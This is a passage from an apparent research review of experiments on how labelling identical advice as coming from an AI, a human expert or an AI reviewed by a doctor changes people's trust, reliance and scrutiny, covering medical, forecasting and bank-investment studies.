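Having to explain the process lowered every rating of understanding, but more for humans than for algorithms. Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens because people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another human does the same. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge a defendant's risk and told others that people find it very difficult. In the "easy" group, rated understanding of the judge fell by 1.38 points after the explanation task, compared with 0.72 for the algorithm. In the "difficult" group, the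 judge's rating fell by only 0.48. Asking people to describe how they differed from a radiologist also reduced how much they overestimated their understanding of the radiologist, but made little difference for the algorithm.

If this mechanism is right, people check human advice less because they think they know the reasoning behind it. Asking them to explain how the source reached its answer should make them check more, and the increase should be larger for the doctor's advice than for the AI's. Bonezzi and colleagues measured understanding and, in one experiment, trust, but not how much people checked the advice, so this prediction remains open.

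Remedies for algorithm aversion may make scrutiny worse. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) found in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* that brief interventions to increase people's sense of understanding an algorithm made them more willing to use it. But Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that believing an explanation was available made people feel they understood an algorithm, even if they never read the explanation, and that this could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason.

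### Having someone to hold responsible

Patients can complain about a doctor, but it's less clear whom to blame for a bad answer from software. Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, list users' inability to shift responsibility and blame to automated systems among the reasons for lower trust in them. If being able to shift blame matters, a "doctor" label should make people more willing to act on advice without changing how often they expect it to be right. Researchers could test this by asking people about both. People would probably also check the advice less if they felt that a mistake would be the doctor's fault, especially when they have to justify a decision to others, as managers do.

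That last step assumes that giving the doctor more responsibility leaves the reader with less. In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?* (2024), university students read about automation failures and rated how responsible the operators, the developers and the AI were, and their ratings added up to more than 100%. A patient could likewise hold the doctor fully responsible and still feel obliged to check the dose.

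### Careful thought or a rule of thumb

According to dual-process theories of persuasion, people weigh a message's arguments if they are motivated and able to think about them. Otherwise, they rely on cues such as the source, and apply a rule like "trust it if an expert checked it".

Suppose careful readers accept 80% of sound advice and 40% of flawed advice under any label, while other readers go by the label alone and accept 75% of everything labelled "doctor" and 50% of everything labelled "AI". The second group accepts less advice when the label is "AI", but is no better at telling sound advice from flawed advice (d' is zero under both labels). A label improves scrutiny only if it makes some of these readers careful, and it damages scrutiny if it makes careful readers go by the label alone.

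Readers who know what they are looking for may hardly use the label. In *Vis Ex Machina* (Zehrung, Correll and colleagues, 2021), 114 people compared sets of charts about films, one labelled "human-curated" and the other "algorithmically generated". Participants had generally said beforehand that they preferred human recommendations, but they judged the charts mostly by whether they contained the data they wanted. A patient with no medical training can't judge a paragraph about acid reflux this way, so the label is likely to matter more.

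A label can influence people even when they read carefully. Ballot and colleagues cite a theory that considering both the source and the content takes more effort than considering the content alone. Someone worried about their health may use the label as additional evidence. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, the AI label made people harder to persuade but did not significantly change how much they argued back (p = 0.06).

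A label might make people think more carefully by surprising them. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) suggests that people may examine a system more closely when it violates their expectations. But surprise can also make people doubt themselves. Di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) studied when people try to understand an unexpected AI suggestion and when they blindly accept or reject it. People whose own understanding of the task had just failed unexpectedly were more likely to accept the suggestion blindly. An unexpected "AI" label may therefore lead readers to check the advice if they are confident, but to accept it without checking if they are unsure.

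### Rival predictions for hybrid labels

Readers can draw inferences about both the AI and the doctor from a label such as "AI, reviewed by a doctor", and they could combine these inferences in several ways.

Readers may add together the strengths of both sources in hybrid advice, crediting the AI with consistency and the doctor with attention to their own case and responsibility for the result. They should then trust hybrid advice more than advice from either source alone, and check it less because they have fewer worries. Some evidence supports this. Longoni and colleagues found no reluctance to use an AI provider when a human oversaw its decisions. NYU Stern's summary of that work quotes Bonezzi recommending that physicians "verify and endorse" AI recommendations. *A Conceptual Framework for User Trust in AI Biosensors* describes carers of people with dementia who often mistrusted an app's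 pain scores until a clinician showed that the scores matched visible discomfort. But in these cases the human may only have removed a worry about the AI. If people trust hybrid advice no more than a doctor's, the AI has added nothing to their trust, which would count against the prediction.

**The AI part may lower trust in the human part.** Readers may trust hybrid advice less than a doctor's advice because they suspect that the doctor only skimmed the AI's draft, or because they extend their dislike of AI to the whole. Reis and colleagues found that participants rated advice lower whenever its label mentioned AI, which fits this explanation. But the pattern would be similar if readers simply averaged their trust in the two sources. If they rate a doctor's advice 6 out of 7 and an AI's 4, averaging would put the hybrid at 5, while a strong loss of trust in the human part would leave it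 close to 4. Equal trust in the doctor and the hybrid would be evidence against both explanations. Readers who distrust the AI part would probably also check hybrid advice about as much as AI advice.

These two sets of results may differ because of who made the decision. In the experiment by Longoni and colleagues, a human made the decision with support from an AI, whereas in the study by Reis and colleagues, the doctor revised the AI's work.

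When a hybrid label mentions a reviewer, readers may infer that they don't need to check the advice themselves. If so, they should open the leaflet less often than under an "AI" label and accept more wrong advice. The evidence is indirect. Ostinelli and colleagues found that people felt they understood an algorithm because they could have read an explanation, and a reviewer might similarly replace a check that the reader could have made. If readers checked hybrid advice as much as AI advice and accepted no more of its errors, that would count against the prediction. Adding a label such as "doctor, reviewed by a second doctor" would help separate the effect of mentioning a review from the effect of mentioning a doctor.

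Checking hybrid advice less can be reasonable, because human review may make it more accurate. If 20% of an AI's drafts are wrong and a doctor corrects three quarters of those, 5% of the advice readers receive is wrong. If the doctor corrects one in ten, 18% is wrong. Researchers could give each set of figures to a different group of readers. Readers who consider accuracy should check much more in the second group than in the first, while those who rely on the rule "an expert checked this" should check equally little in both.

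A hybrid label could also lower both readers' trust in the advice and how much they check it, because a reader can dislike the AI's involvement and still rely on the doctor to do the checking.

### "Algorithm", "computer program" or "AI"

What the machine is called also affects these inferences. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* compared ten names for the same kind of system in two studies, with 397 and 622 participants. The name changed how complex, human-like, competent, fair and trustworthy the system seemed. Candrian and Scherer note that "artificial intelligence" suggested the most complexity. The name did not affect how people rated the system's ability compared with a human's. Neither study measured how carefully people check advice.

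Candrian and Scherer tested how the labels "AI" and "algorithmic" affect trust after a mistake. In their first experiment, 286 people forecast students' grades over 12 rounds with help from a system given one of the two labels. The systems gave identical forecasts, which were nearly perfect except in round six, when they were off by more than 20%. After the error, trust was 67 out of 100 for the "AI" system and 57 for the "algorithmic" one. People also thought the "algorithmic" system was more likely to make a similar error again. In two further experiments with stock prices, people again trusted the "AI" more after an error.

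A reader who thinks an error was a one-off has less reason to keep checking. That conclusion would have been right in this experiment, because the later forecasts were accurate again, but with a persistent fault it would lead readers to miss the next error. Candrian and Scherer acknowledge that they also described one system as following fixed rules and the other as learning from data, so the labels alone may not have produced the difference. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) points to the same inference, since people in its five studies (1,167 participants) used an algorithm more when it was labelled as "learning".

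Other comparisons give no simple ranking of terms. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, found that people gave more weight to advice from an "algorithm" than from a "chatbot". They did so both when predicting stock prices and when judging romantic attraction, so beliefs about which tasks suit each system don't easily explain the difference. Candrian and Scherer suggest that wording may also explain why two earlier studies of hiring had conflicting results. In one, people preferred a human manager to an "algorithm", but in the other they preferred an "AI" to a human.

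Sometimes the label makes no difference. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Compared with no label, a basic AI disclosure did not significantly change how they perceived the chatbot. Many of them had probably already assumed they were talking to an AI.

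## Human and algorithm labels on identical advice

Experiments that give people identical advice labelled as either AI or human provide a baseline for judging the effect of hybrid labels such as "AI, reviewed by a doctor". Their results seem to conflict, because people avoid algorithms in some experiments and favour them in others. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the experiments asked people to do.

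### Avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion*, the 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that gave the effect its name, did not compare labels on identical advice. In it, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well MBA students had done. Three groups first saw 15 forecasts alongside the true results. The forecasts were a statistical model's, their own, or both. A fourth group saw none. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

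People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Three further studies found the same pattern. In two of them, people ranked American states by airline passengers and made nearly twice as much error as the model. Across all the studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but as a group they still chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform.

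Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In the first study, confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. People's confidence in their own forecasts did not change significantly when they saw how they had done, falling from 2.70 to 2.47.

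Unrealistic expectations of the model may have contributed. In the largest study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it could get only 6. They also expected to get 17 right themselves and could get only about 2, so high expectations of the model can't be the whole explanation.

In the admissions studies, participants had to commit to one source for all ten forecasts before seeing any of them, so they could not accept the model's good forecasts and reject its bad ones. The studies therefore measured which adviser people want after seeing its record, but not how critically they would evaluate a particular piece of advice.

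### More weight on advice called algorithmic

Logg and colleagues did put different labels on identical advice, and found the opposite preference. Their advice was usually the average of earlier participants' answers. They could truthfully attribute it to either people or an algorithm, because averaging is a simple algorithm. In the first experiment, participants guessed the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again.

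| Task | Who the human label named | Weight of advice, human label | Weight of advice, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | Participants in an earlier experiment | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A song's position in the charts | 275 other participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How attractive someone would find a possible date | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A man's weight, repeated | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

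The gap in favour of the algorithm label stayed between 0.12 and 0.16, even for advice about romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers with expertise in judgement to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they predicted a gap of 0.14 in favour of the human label.

In another experiment, 301 online participants and 70 American national security professionals with forecasting experience estimated the man's weight and the probability of three events, such as Britain formally starting its exit from the EU before July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic, while the professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When given algorithmic advice, the professionals forecast less accurately than the online participants. This is weak evidence about how professionals would do over many forecasts, because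 the comparison rests on only three events, one of which happened even though the advice had put its probability at 12%.

People can favour algorithmic advice and still use too little of it. In a final experiment, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. According to Logg and colleagues, the most accurate weights would have been 0.5 for the person and 1 for the algorithm, so participants underweighted the algorithm's advice by more.

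### Harder questions

An algorithm label seems to increase people's reliance on advice more when the question is hard. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked people to estimate how many people were in a photograph, from 15 up to 5,000. The advice was labelled as coming from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first experiment, each of the 530 participants saw only one label, and the advice was always correct. The algorithm label raised the weight of advice by about 0.11 on easy pictures and by a further 0.04 on hard ones.

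In the second experiment, 514 people saw both labels, on different pictures. The gap on easy pictures shrank to 0.03, which was not significant, but the extra 0.04 on hard pictures remained. This extra gap was almost the same size in all three experiments. It is small, but it occurs where people are least able to check the answer. Bogert and colleagues note that earlier work had found no effect of difficulty, or the opposite effect, so the pattern may depend on the task.

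### Whether to use advice, then how much

The average weight people give to advice combines how many of them use it and how far those people move their answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues measured the two separately. Participants marked their answer and their confidence on a slider, saw the advice and could then move the slider. The researchers counted the advice as used if the answer shifted by more than the width of the slider's knob.

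In three tasks, people used the advice more often when it was labelled as coming from an AI than when it was labelled as coming from a human. The rates were 52% and 46% for dating paintings, 55% and 48% for recognising cities, and 48% and 42% for guessing whether someone earned at least $50,000. For spotting sarcasm, people used the advice more often under the human label (40%) than under the AI label (34%). These differences matched participants' expectations, as they generally thought AI would do better than the average person at the first three tasks and worse at sarcasm. People who changed their answers changed them by similar amounts under both labels.

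A difference in average weight could therefore come entirely from the first step, deciding whether to use the advice at all. If everyone who uses the advice moves halfway towards it, usage rates of 52% and 46% give average weights of 0.26 and 0.23. These figures don't measure how carefully people read the advice.

The label made no visible difference to 37 dermatologists who decided from photographs whether to biopsy a skin lesion. They used the advice in 29.7% of cases when the label named an AI and in 29.8% when it named a human. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points. Vodrahalli and colleagues point out that doctors normally get human advice from colleagues they know, whereas the human in their experiment was anonymous.

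### Why the results point both ways

Logg and colleagues used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues to test which adviser people choose, rather than how they use advice they have already received. Participants chose without seeing any past forecasts. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, and when it was their own estimate, 66% did. If an experiment offers no other human to choose, a preference for one's own judgement can therefore look like a dislike of algorithms.

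A study's procedure can also change the apparent effect of feedback. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (Harvey and De Baets, 2024) started from conflicting results in two kinds of study. In some, people forecast from facts about each case, such as an applicant's test scores, and preferred algorithms until they received feedback on the outcomes, after which they preferred human judgement. In others, people continued a series of past values, such as monthly sales, and showed the reverse pattern.

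The two groups of studies differed in method as well as task. The first had people choose between forecasts, while the second gave them advice and measured how they used it. When Harvey and De Baets had people choose between forecasts of a series, the conflict between the findings on feedback disappeared, which suggests that the difference in method had caused it. In two further experiments, the wording of the labels also influenced which forecasts people chose.

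Feedback lets people see an algorithm's errors. Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues did not learn how accurate the algorithm had been, while those of Dietvorst and colleagues saw it make repeated errors. Someone who reads a single paragraph about acid reflux gets no such feedback, but a doctor who uses the same diagnostic software every day does. A label that raises reliance in a one-off experiment might therefore stop doing so once regular users have seen a few mistakes. However, feedback need not favour the human. In a second experiment, Harvey and De Baets found that showing people how accurate the two kinds of forecast were could eliminate the effect of feedback.

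### Peers, experts and chatbots

"Human" can refer to a stranger or a specialist, and people treat the two very differently. In Fu and Hanaki's (2024) *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, students at the University of Osaka read news articles and estimated what share of each a person had written, the rest being AI-generated. They then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from other students. In sessions held in 2023 and 2024, they gave ChatGPT's estimates a weight of 0.59 and other students' estimates 0.33.

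New sessions in 2025 added linguists as advisers. Students gave the linguists' advice a weight of 0.55 and ChatGPT's a weight of 0.51. ChatGPT's earlier weight, however, was higher than the linguists' 0.55. Both differences were statistically significant, but the comparison within 2025 is fairer because those groups followed the same procedure.

Fu and Hanaki suspect that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI-generated text had changed in the meantime. They had also moved a survey from after the task to before it, but this is a less likely explanation because the weight on other students' estimates was still 0.32 after the same change. Unlike in the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the source affected both whether students used the advice and how far they then shifted their estimates. But each source supplied its own estimates, so part of the difference may come from the advice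 itself.

When the human is a health professional, people rate advice labelled as human as more credible than the same advice labelled as AI. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional patient received the same advice from a licensed nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Average credibility out of 5 was 3.53 for the nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Describing the AI as trained on medical data brought no significant benefit over a general chatbot.

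The experiment also varied whether the advice matched common expectations. For chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care, while the counterintuitive advice was to manage acid reflux, because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Participants rated how credible the advice was and whether the patient should take it. Intuitiveness accounted for about 5% of the variation in whether they thought the patient should take the advice, and the labelled source for about 1%, after allowing for the other factors. Each accounted for about 3% of the variation in credibility ratings.

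Participants marked down counterintuitive advice by about the same amount under every label. They seem to have judged the content by the same standard whatever the source, then given the nurse some extra credit. However, they were giving opinions about a fictional patient, and the researchers excluded anyone who could not name the source.

In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played a city manager as part of a university assignment. They forecast things such as the number of applications for a grant, with advice from an "enterprise AI" (the city's own system), a "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or a human expert. The estimated weight on the advice was 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for each of the others, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, from 0.42 to 0.79 for the enterprise AI and from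 0.37 to 0.71 for the expert.

A second way of calculating the weights reverses the order, with 0.44 for the expert, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.38 for the enterprise AI. The first method pools all the forecasts and gives more influence to those where the advice was far from the initial answer. The second averages each person's weight of advice, so large and small gaps count equally. For example, if one person moves 80 of a possible 100 units toward the advice and another moves none of a possible 10, the average weight is 0.4 but the pooled estimate is about 0.79.

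Neither method can isolate the label's effect, because each source was paired with its own forecasting tasks and everyone saw the sources in the same order. If the tasks paired with the enterprise AI were harder, people would have had reason to rely more on advice, whatever its source. Liu and Sinchaisri acknowledge this limitation.

### Which experiments included bad advice

Most of these results concern how much people use advice. Testing how critically they evaluate it requires comparing their responses to good and bad advice under each label, which few of the experiments did.

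In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 doctors advice labelled as coming from an AI or from an experienced radiologist. All the advice was correct, so the experiment could not show whether the label affected how well doctors caught errors. When the X-ray had no markings to show where the problem was, the AI label roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis compared with the radiologist label (an odds ratio of 2.10). With markings, the same statistical model implies a ratio of only about 1.2, though the difference between the two ratios was not significant.

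The doctors may have accepted the AI's advice more readily or looked harder at the image, and the results can't distinguish between these explanations because there was no wrong advice to reject. According to the paper's abstract, doctors rated AI advice more highly, but the estimated difference was 0.03 points on a seven-point scale and was not statistically significant.

The experiment by Landrum and colleagues varied the content of the advice but not its accuracy. The counterintuitive advice was also sound, so marking it down was, if anything, a mistake. Vodrahalli and colleagues included wrong advice, but their main results do not show separately how often people accepted right and wrong advice under each label. The AI label produced larger gains in accuracy than the human label on three of the four tasks, but because the advice was right at least 73% of the time, people could have achieved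 this simply by accepting more of it.

In the Osaka experiments, the quality of the estimates varied from one article to the next. Students were more likely to improve their answer after seeing an estimate from ChatGPT than one from another student when the estimate was good, and less likely when it was poor. We would expect this if students followed ChatGPT further regardless of quality. On average, students gave more weight to better estimates, even though nobody told them which were better. But good estimates probably also tended to be closer to what the students already thought, and Fu and Hanaki found that students who used the advice moved a smaller share of the way towards it when the gap was large.

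In 2025, the linguists' estimates were slightly less accurate than ChatGPT's (0.69 against 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect), yet students gave the linguists' estimates more weight. This raises further doubt about whether people rely more on better advice. Fu and Hanaki are cautious about this comparison because the linguists, unlike the students, were not paid for accuracy.

The most direct test is the third experiment by Bogert and colleagues. Half the advice gave the correct number of people in a picture, and half gave twice that number. Bad advice received 0.11 less weight than good advice when it was labelled as coming from a crowd, and over 0.14 less when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. This difference was small but significant (p = 0.043), so the algorithm label made people slightly more selective.

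Bogert and colleagues describe this as a harsher penalty for algorithms that give bad advice, relative to good advice from the same source. Their regression estimates imply that, on easy pictures, people still gave bad advice about 0.06 more weight when it was labelled "algorithm" than when it was labelled "other people". The increase for good advice was about 0.09.

Even this selectivity may partly reflect how far the advice is from a person's first guess. Advice that is twice the right answer is usually further from that guess than correct advice is, and people may discount anything that seems far off without examining it.

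On hard pictures, the same estimates, when combined, imply that people gave good and bad advice roughly equal weight under both labels. Someone looking at a photograph of 15 people can see that 30 is wrong, but few can tell 2,000 people from 4,000. Yet the algorithm label added the most weight on these hard pictures, about 0.10 for bad advice and 0.13 for good.

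## Whether a hybrid label raises trust and use of advice

Researchers can compare a label such as "AI, reviewed by a doctor" with one that names only the AI or one that names only the doctor. The first comparison is useful to a company that already offers AI advice and wants to know whether people will trust it more if a doctor reviews it. The second is useful to a clinic whose doctors have begun to use AI and that wants to know what it will lose by disclosing this.

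### Trust in medical advice

Reis and colleagues made both comparisons. Each participant read four short exchanges between a patient and an adviser, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, reflux disease and agoraphobia (a fear of places that are hard to leave). In the first study, 1,050 people rated the answers on seven-point scales. Reliability ratings were 0.29 standard deviations higher under the "doctor" label than under the hybrid label, and 0.28 higher than under the "AI" label. These differences are small. A randomly chosen reader from the "doctor" group would give a higher rating than one from the hybrid group about 58% of the time.

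Reliability ratings did not differ significantly between the hybrid and AI labels. With 350 people per label, the study could rule out a difference of more than about 0.22 standard deviations, so telling readers that a doctor had revised the AI's answer did little or nothing to make it seem more reliable. Empathy ratings followed the same pattern. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand, which suggests that mentioning AI did not simply lower every rating.

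The second study, of 1,230 people representative of the UK population, replicated these results and added a question about willingness to follow the advice. Willingness was at least 0.31 standard deviations lower under the AI and hybrid labels than under the doctor label. Participants could also save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers, and about the same share did so under each label (19.3% for the doctor, 18.5% for the AI and 22.9% for the hybrid).

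The link result is weaker evidence than it may seem. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the hybrid and the doctor runs from about 2 percentage points in the doctor's favour to 9 in the hybrid's, so the study can't show that interest was equal. Saving a link also shows only that someone wants to look at a tool, not that they intend to take its advice.

A smaller experiment produced the same ranking. Guo and Chen (2025), in *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, had 249 Chinese undergraduates read an online consultation about symptoms of AIDS or heart disease. The adviser was an AI, a "human-involved AI" or a human doctor, and always gave the same diagnosis. On a seven-point scale, credibility averaged 4.85 for the doctor, 4.56 for the human-involved AI and 4.55 for the AI. Persuasion scores, which covered accepting the diagnosis and taking the medication,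 were 4.78, 4.39 and 4.34 respectively.

Guo and Chen also checked how participants had understood the labels by asking whether the adviser was an autonomous AI. On a scale where lower scores meant more autonomy, the AI scored 2.71, the human-involved AI 3.20 and the doctor 5.52. The hybrid's score was therefore only about 17% of the way from the AI's to the doctor's. If readers hardly notice the human in a hybrid label, we should expect them to rate the advice much as they rate an AI's.

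Explaining the diagnosis had a much larger effect than changing the label. It raised the source's credibility from 4.20 to 5.12, a gain about three times the gap between the doctor and the AI. However, everyone read the short version without an explanation before the longer one, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the case twice.

In both experiments, the hybrid adviser was mainly a machine, with a human in a lesser role. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) instead studied a human who uses a machine. They showed 1,276 American adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors, which either did not mention AI or stated that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment.

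| What the advertisement mentioned | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

People rated the doctor lower on every five-point scale when AI was mentioned, even if the doctor used it only for paperwork. Ratings did not differ significantly between the three uses of AI. Administrative software has little effect on whether a diagnosis is right, so people may have been reacting to the kind of doctor who advertises AI as much as to the quality of care. Participants received no advice, and the comparison group saw a doctor who did not mention AI, rather than one who promised to avoid it.

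Swain and colleagues found that a hybrid label can make people trust an AI much more, whereas the evidence so far suggests that it doesn't raise trust in an AI and somewhat lowers trust in a doctor. They asked 879 members of a Dutch hospital's patient panel, with an average age of 62, to imagine checking a mole with an app, either out of worry or out of curiosity. Each person saw a high-risk and a low-risk result from AI alone, and one of each from AI supervised remotely by a dermatologist.

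Average trust was 76.9 out of 100 with the dermatologist and 65.7 without. Judging by the reported standard errors, that gap is about half a standard deviation. The first study by Reis and colleagues could have missed a gap between hybrid and AI advice only if it was less than half that size. The odds of stronger intentions to follow the advice were 1.7 times as high with the dermatologist. After a high-risk result, the share of people who would contact their family doctor the same day rose from 58% to 66%. After a low-risk result, the share who would just watch the mole or do nothing rose from 45% to 57%.

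Swain and colleagues conclude that trust fully explained the change in intentions, because the label made no significant difference to intentions once they controlled for trust. But they did not vary trust independently of the label, and participants rated their trust just before saying what they would do. Some may have stated intentions that matched the trust rating they had just given. The experiment gives good evidence that the dermatologist raised both trust and intentions, but weaker evidence that trust caused the increase in intentions.

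### Preferring hybrid advice and using it

Stated trust matters little if people treat advice the same way whatever its source. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023), people forecast geopolitical events and then revised their forecasts after seeing advice. They said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. In the second of two studies, participants preferred hybrid advice to either, whatever the subject.

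None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was. People decided whether to revise a forecast mainly by how far the advice was from their own view and how confident the adviser was compared with them. The label may add little because people can easily judge that distance themselves. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance of happening, for example, can see at once that advice of 35% is close and advice of 90% is not.

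One possible explanation is that the participants had not chosen their adviser. People who ask for hybrid advice might take it more seriously than people who are given it unasked. Himmelstein's plan for a further experiment, *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (2022), summarised three earlier studies that made this plausible. In those studies, people revised their forecasts only about half the time, although the advice came from pooled judgements and would have improved their accuracy on average. Given a choice, they picked hybrid advice more often than human or algorithmic advice, even when seeing it reduced the bonus they could earn. Himmelstein predicted that people would revise more often and forecast more accurately when hybrid advice was available.

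*The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two experiments in which people had to request advice from their preferred adviser. They again tended to choose the hybrid. But their choice of adviser made no difference to how they revised their forecasts, and having hybrid advice available did not make their forecasts more accurate.

Charging for advice had a clearer effect than offering a hybrid option, which changed only which advice people asked for. When people were charged, they asked for advice more selectively, and their accuracy improved more when they did ask. They may have saved their requests for questions on which they needed help, or considered the advice more carefully because they had paid for it.

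People may also expect hybrid advice to be better without using it more. *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) reports a judge-advisor experiment with advice from an algorithm, a human expert or a "human-in-the-loop" system. Participants expected the human-in-the-loop system to be the most accurate but did not give its advice more weight.

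This result is puzzling because, within each type of source, people who expected greater accuracy did use the advice more. A small difference in expectations could explain it. If every ten points of expected accuracy added 0.05 to the weight people gave advice, and people expected a hybrid system to be four points more accurate than an algorithm, the hybrid label would add only 0.02, too small an effect for a typical experiment to detect. Alternatively, people who are generally open to advice may both expect more of an adviser and use its advice more. In that case, raising expectations would not necessarily increase use.

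Cillo and colleagues found that explicit information about accuracy increased the use of advice from all three sources, and that people used more accurate sources more, whatever their type. The label "human in the loop" did not by itself lead people to use advice more. A hybrid system that is more accurate can therefore increase the use of its advice by publishing its accuracy record.

### Investment decisions at a bank

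The forecasting experiments suggest that a hybrid label changes what people say they want but not how they use advice. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) found a different result in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, a field experiment with real money, run with a large German savings bank that was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans.

Twenty-seven bankers assessed loans before and after seeing risk estimates from an AI system trained to predict whether borrowers would repay. The bankers always made the final recommendation themselves. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's 30% of the time, so the hybrid advice did contain human judgement. It was about as accurate as the AI's own advice.

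Research assistants then recruited customers at two branches and gave each €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. Customers decided once without advice and again with it, and a lottery paid some of them the outcome of one decision. Each customer saw advice labelled as coming from an AI, a bank manager who had worked with an AI, or a bank manager. The last two groups saw the same hybrid advice, but Yang and colleagues did not tell the "bank manager" group about the AI. The main analysis covers 130 customers, with 42 to 45 under each label.

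After adjustment for customers' initial decisions and other differences, final decisions agreed with the recommendation 15.5 percentage points more often under the hybrid label than under the AI label. This is a large effect on real choices, but the estimate depends on only four of the ten loans. On the other six, the hybrid and AI advice differed in the recommendation or the risk rating. The statistical model gives each version of the advice on a loan its own baseline, so on those six loans the baselines absorb any difference between the groups. On the four loans where both groups saw identical advice, customers agreed with it 79.2% of the time under the hybrid label and 68.3% under the AI label, before any adjustment.

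Mentioning the AI did not significantly reduce agreement compared with naming only the bank manager. Agreement was an estimated 5.4 points lower with the hybrid label, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 points lower to 2 points higher. That range includes no loss, but also a loss nearly as large as the hybrid's advantage over the AI. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment had no truly human advice, so it can't show whether hybrid advice is better than what a banker would have given alone.

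At the bank, customers who saw the hybrid label also read that the manager's commission gave the manager no incentive to mislead them, while those who saw the AI label read nothing comparable. To remove such differences, Yang and colleagues ran an online experiment with 87 people in the final analysis. Both groups saw identical advice, read descriptions of similar length and learned that the adviser was right about 70% of the time. The hybrid label still increased agreement by 7.1 percentage points. That is less than half the estimate from the bank, although the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

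### Expected accuracy or emotional appeal

Customers may have followed the hybrid advice more because they expected it to be more accurate. Before learning who their adviser was, the online participants guessed that a banker would be right 65% of the time, an AI 69% and a banker working with an AI 76%. These figures fit the online result, since people expected more of the hybrid than of the AI. They fit the bank's results less well, because if expected accuracy had determined agreement, the "bank manager" label should have produced the least, but it produced at least as much as the hybrid label.

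Yang and colleagues also controlled for each online participant's guesses, which barely changed the effect of the label. Telling both groups that the adviser was right about 70% of the time had not removed the effect either. Some participants may have doubted that figure and kept their original beliefs, but together these results count against expected accuracy as the main explanation.

Yang and colleagues favour emotional trust as the explanation, meaning that people feel comfortable relying on the adviser. In dual-process theory, the banker's presence would act as a cue, separate from the content of the advice. They expected such a cue to matter most when people were uncertain. At the bank, the hybrid label raised agreement by 21.3 points on riskier loans but by only 9.4 points on safer ones, and the smaller increase was not significant.

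That contrast is weak evidence, because the two estimates do not differ significantly (p is about 0.17, treating them as independent) and the loans differed in more than risk. Of the four loans with identical advice, the two riskier ones came with a recommendation not to invest and the two safer ones with a recommendation to invest. Customers may have been more willing to heed a warning from a banker, regardless of how uncertain they felt.

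The online experiment measured emotional trust directly, along with four alternatives: confidence in the adviser's expertise, disappointment with its accuracy, willingness to give up control and a sense of shared responsibility. Emotional trust was the only measure on which the label's effect was significantly larger when people were less certain of their initial decisions. On average, though, the hybrid label did not significantly increase emotional trust (up 0.31 points) or confidence in the adviser's expertise (up 0.34).

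When Yang and colleagues added emotional trust to the analysis, the label's effect on agreement fell from 7.1 to 5.9 points. Emotional trust accounted for about a sixth of the effect in this sample. Participants reported their emotional trust after deciding, so following the advice may have made them feel more comfortable with the adviser. The evidence against expected accuracy as an explanation is stronger than the evidence for emotional trust, and most of the effect remains unexplained.

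### Why the results conflict

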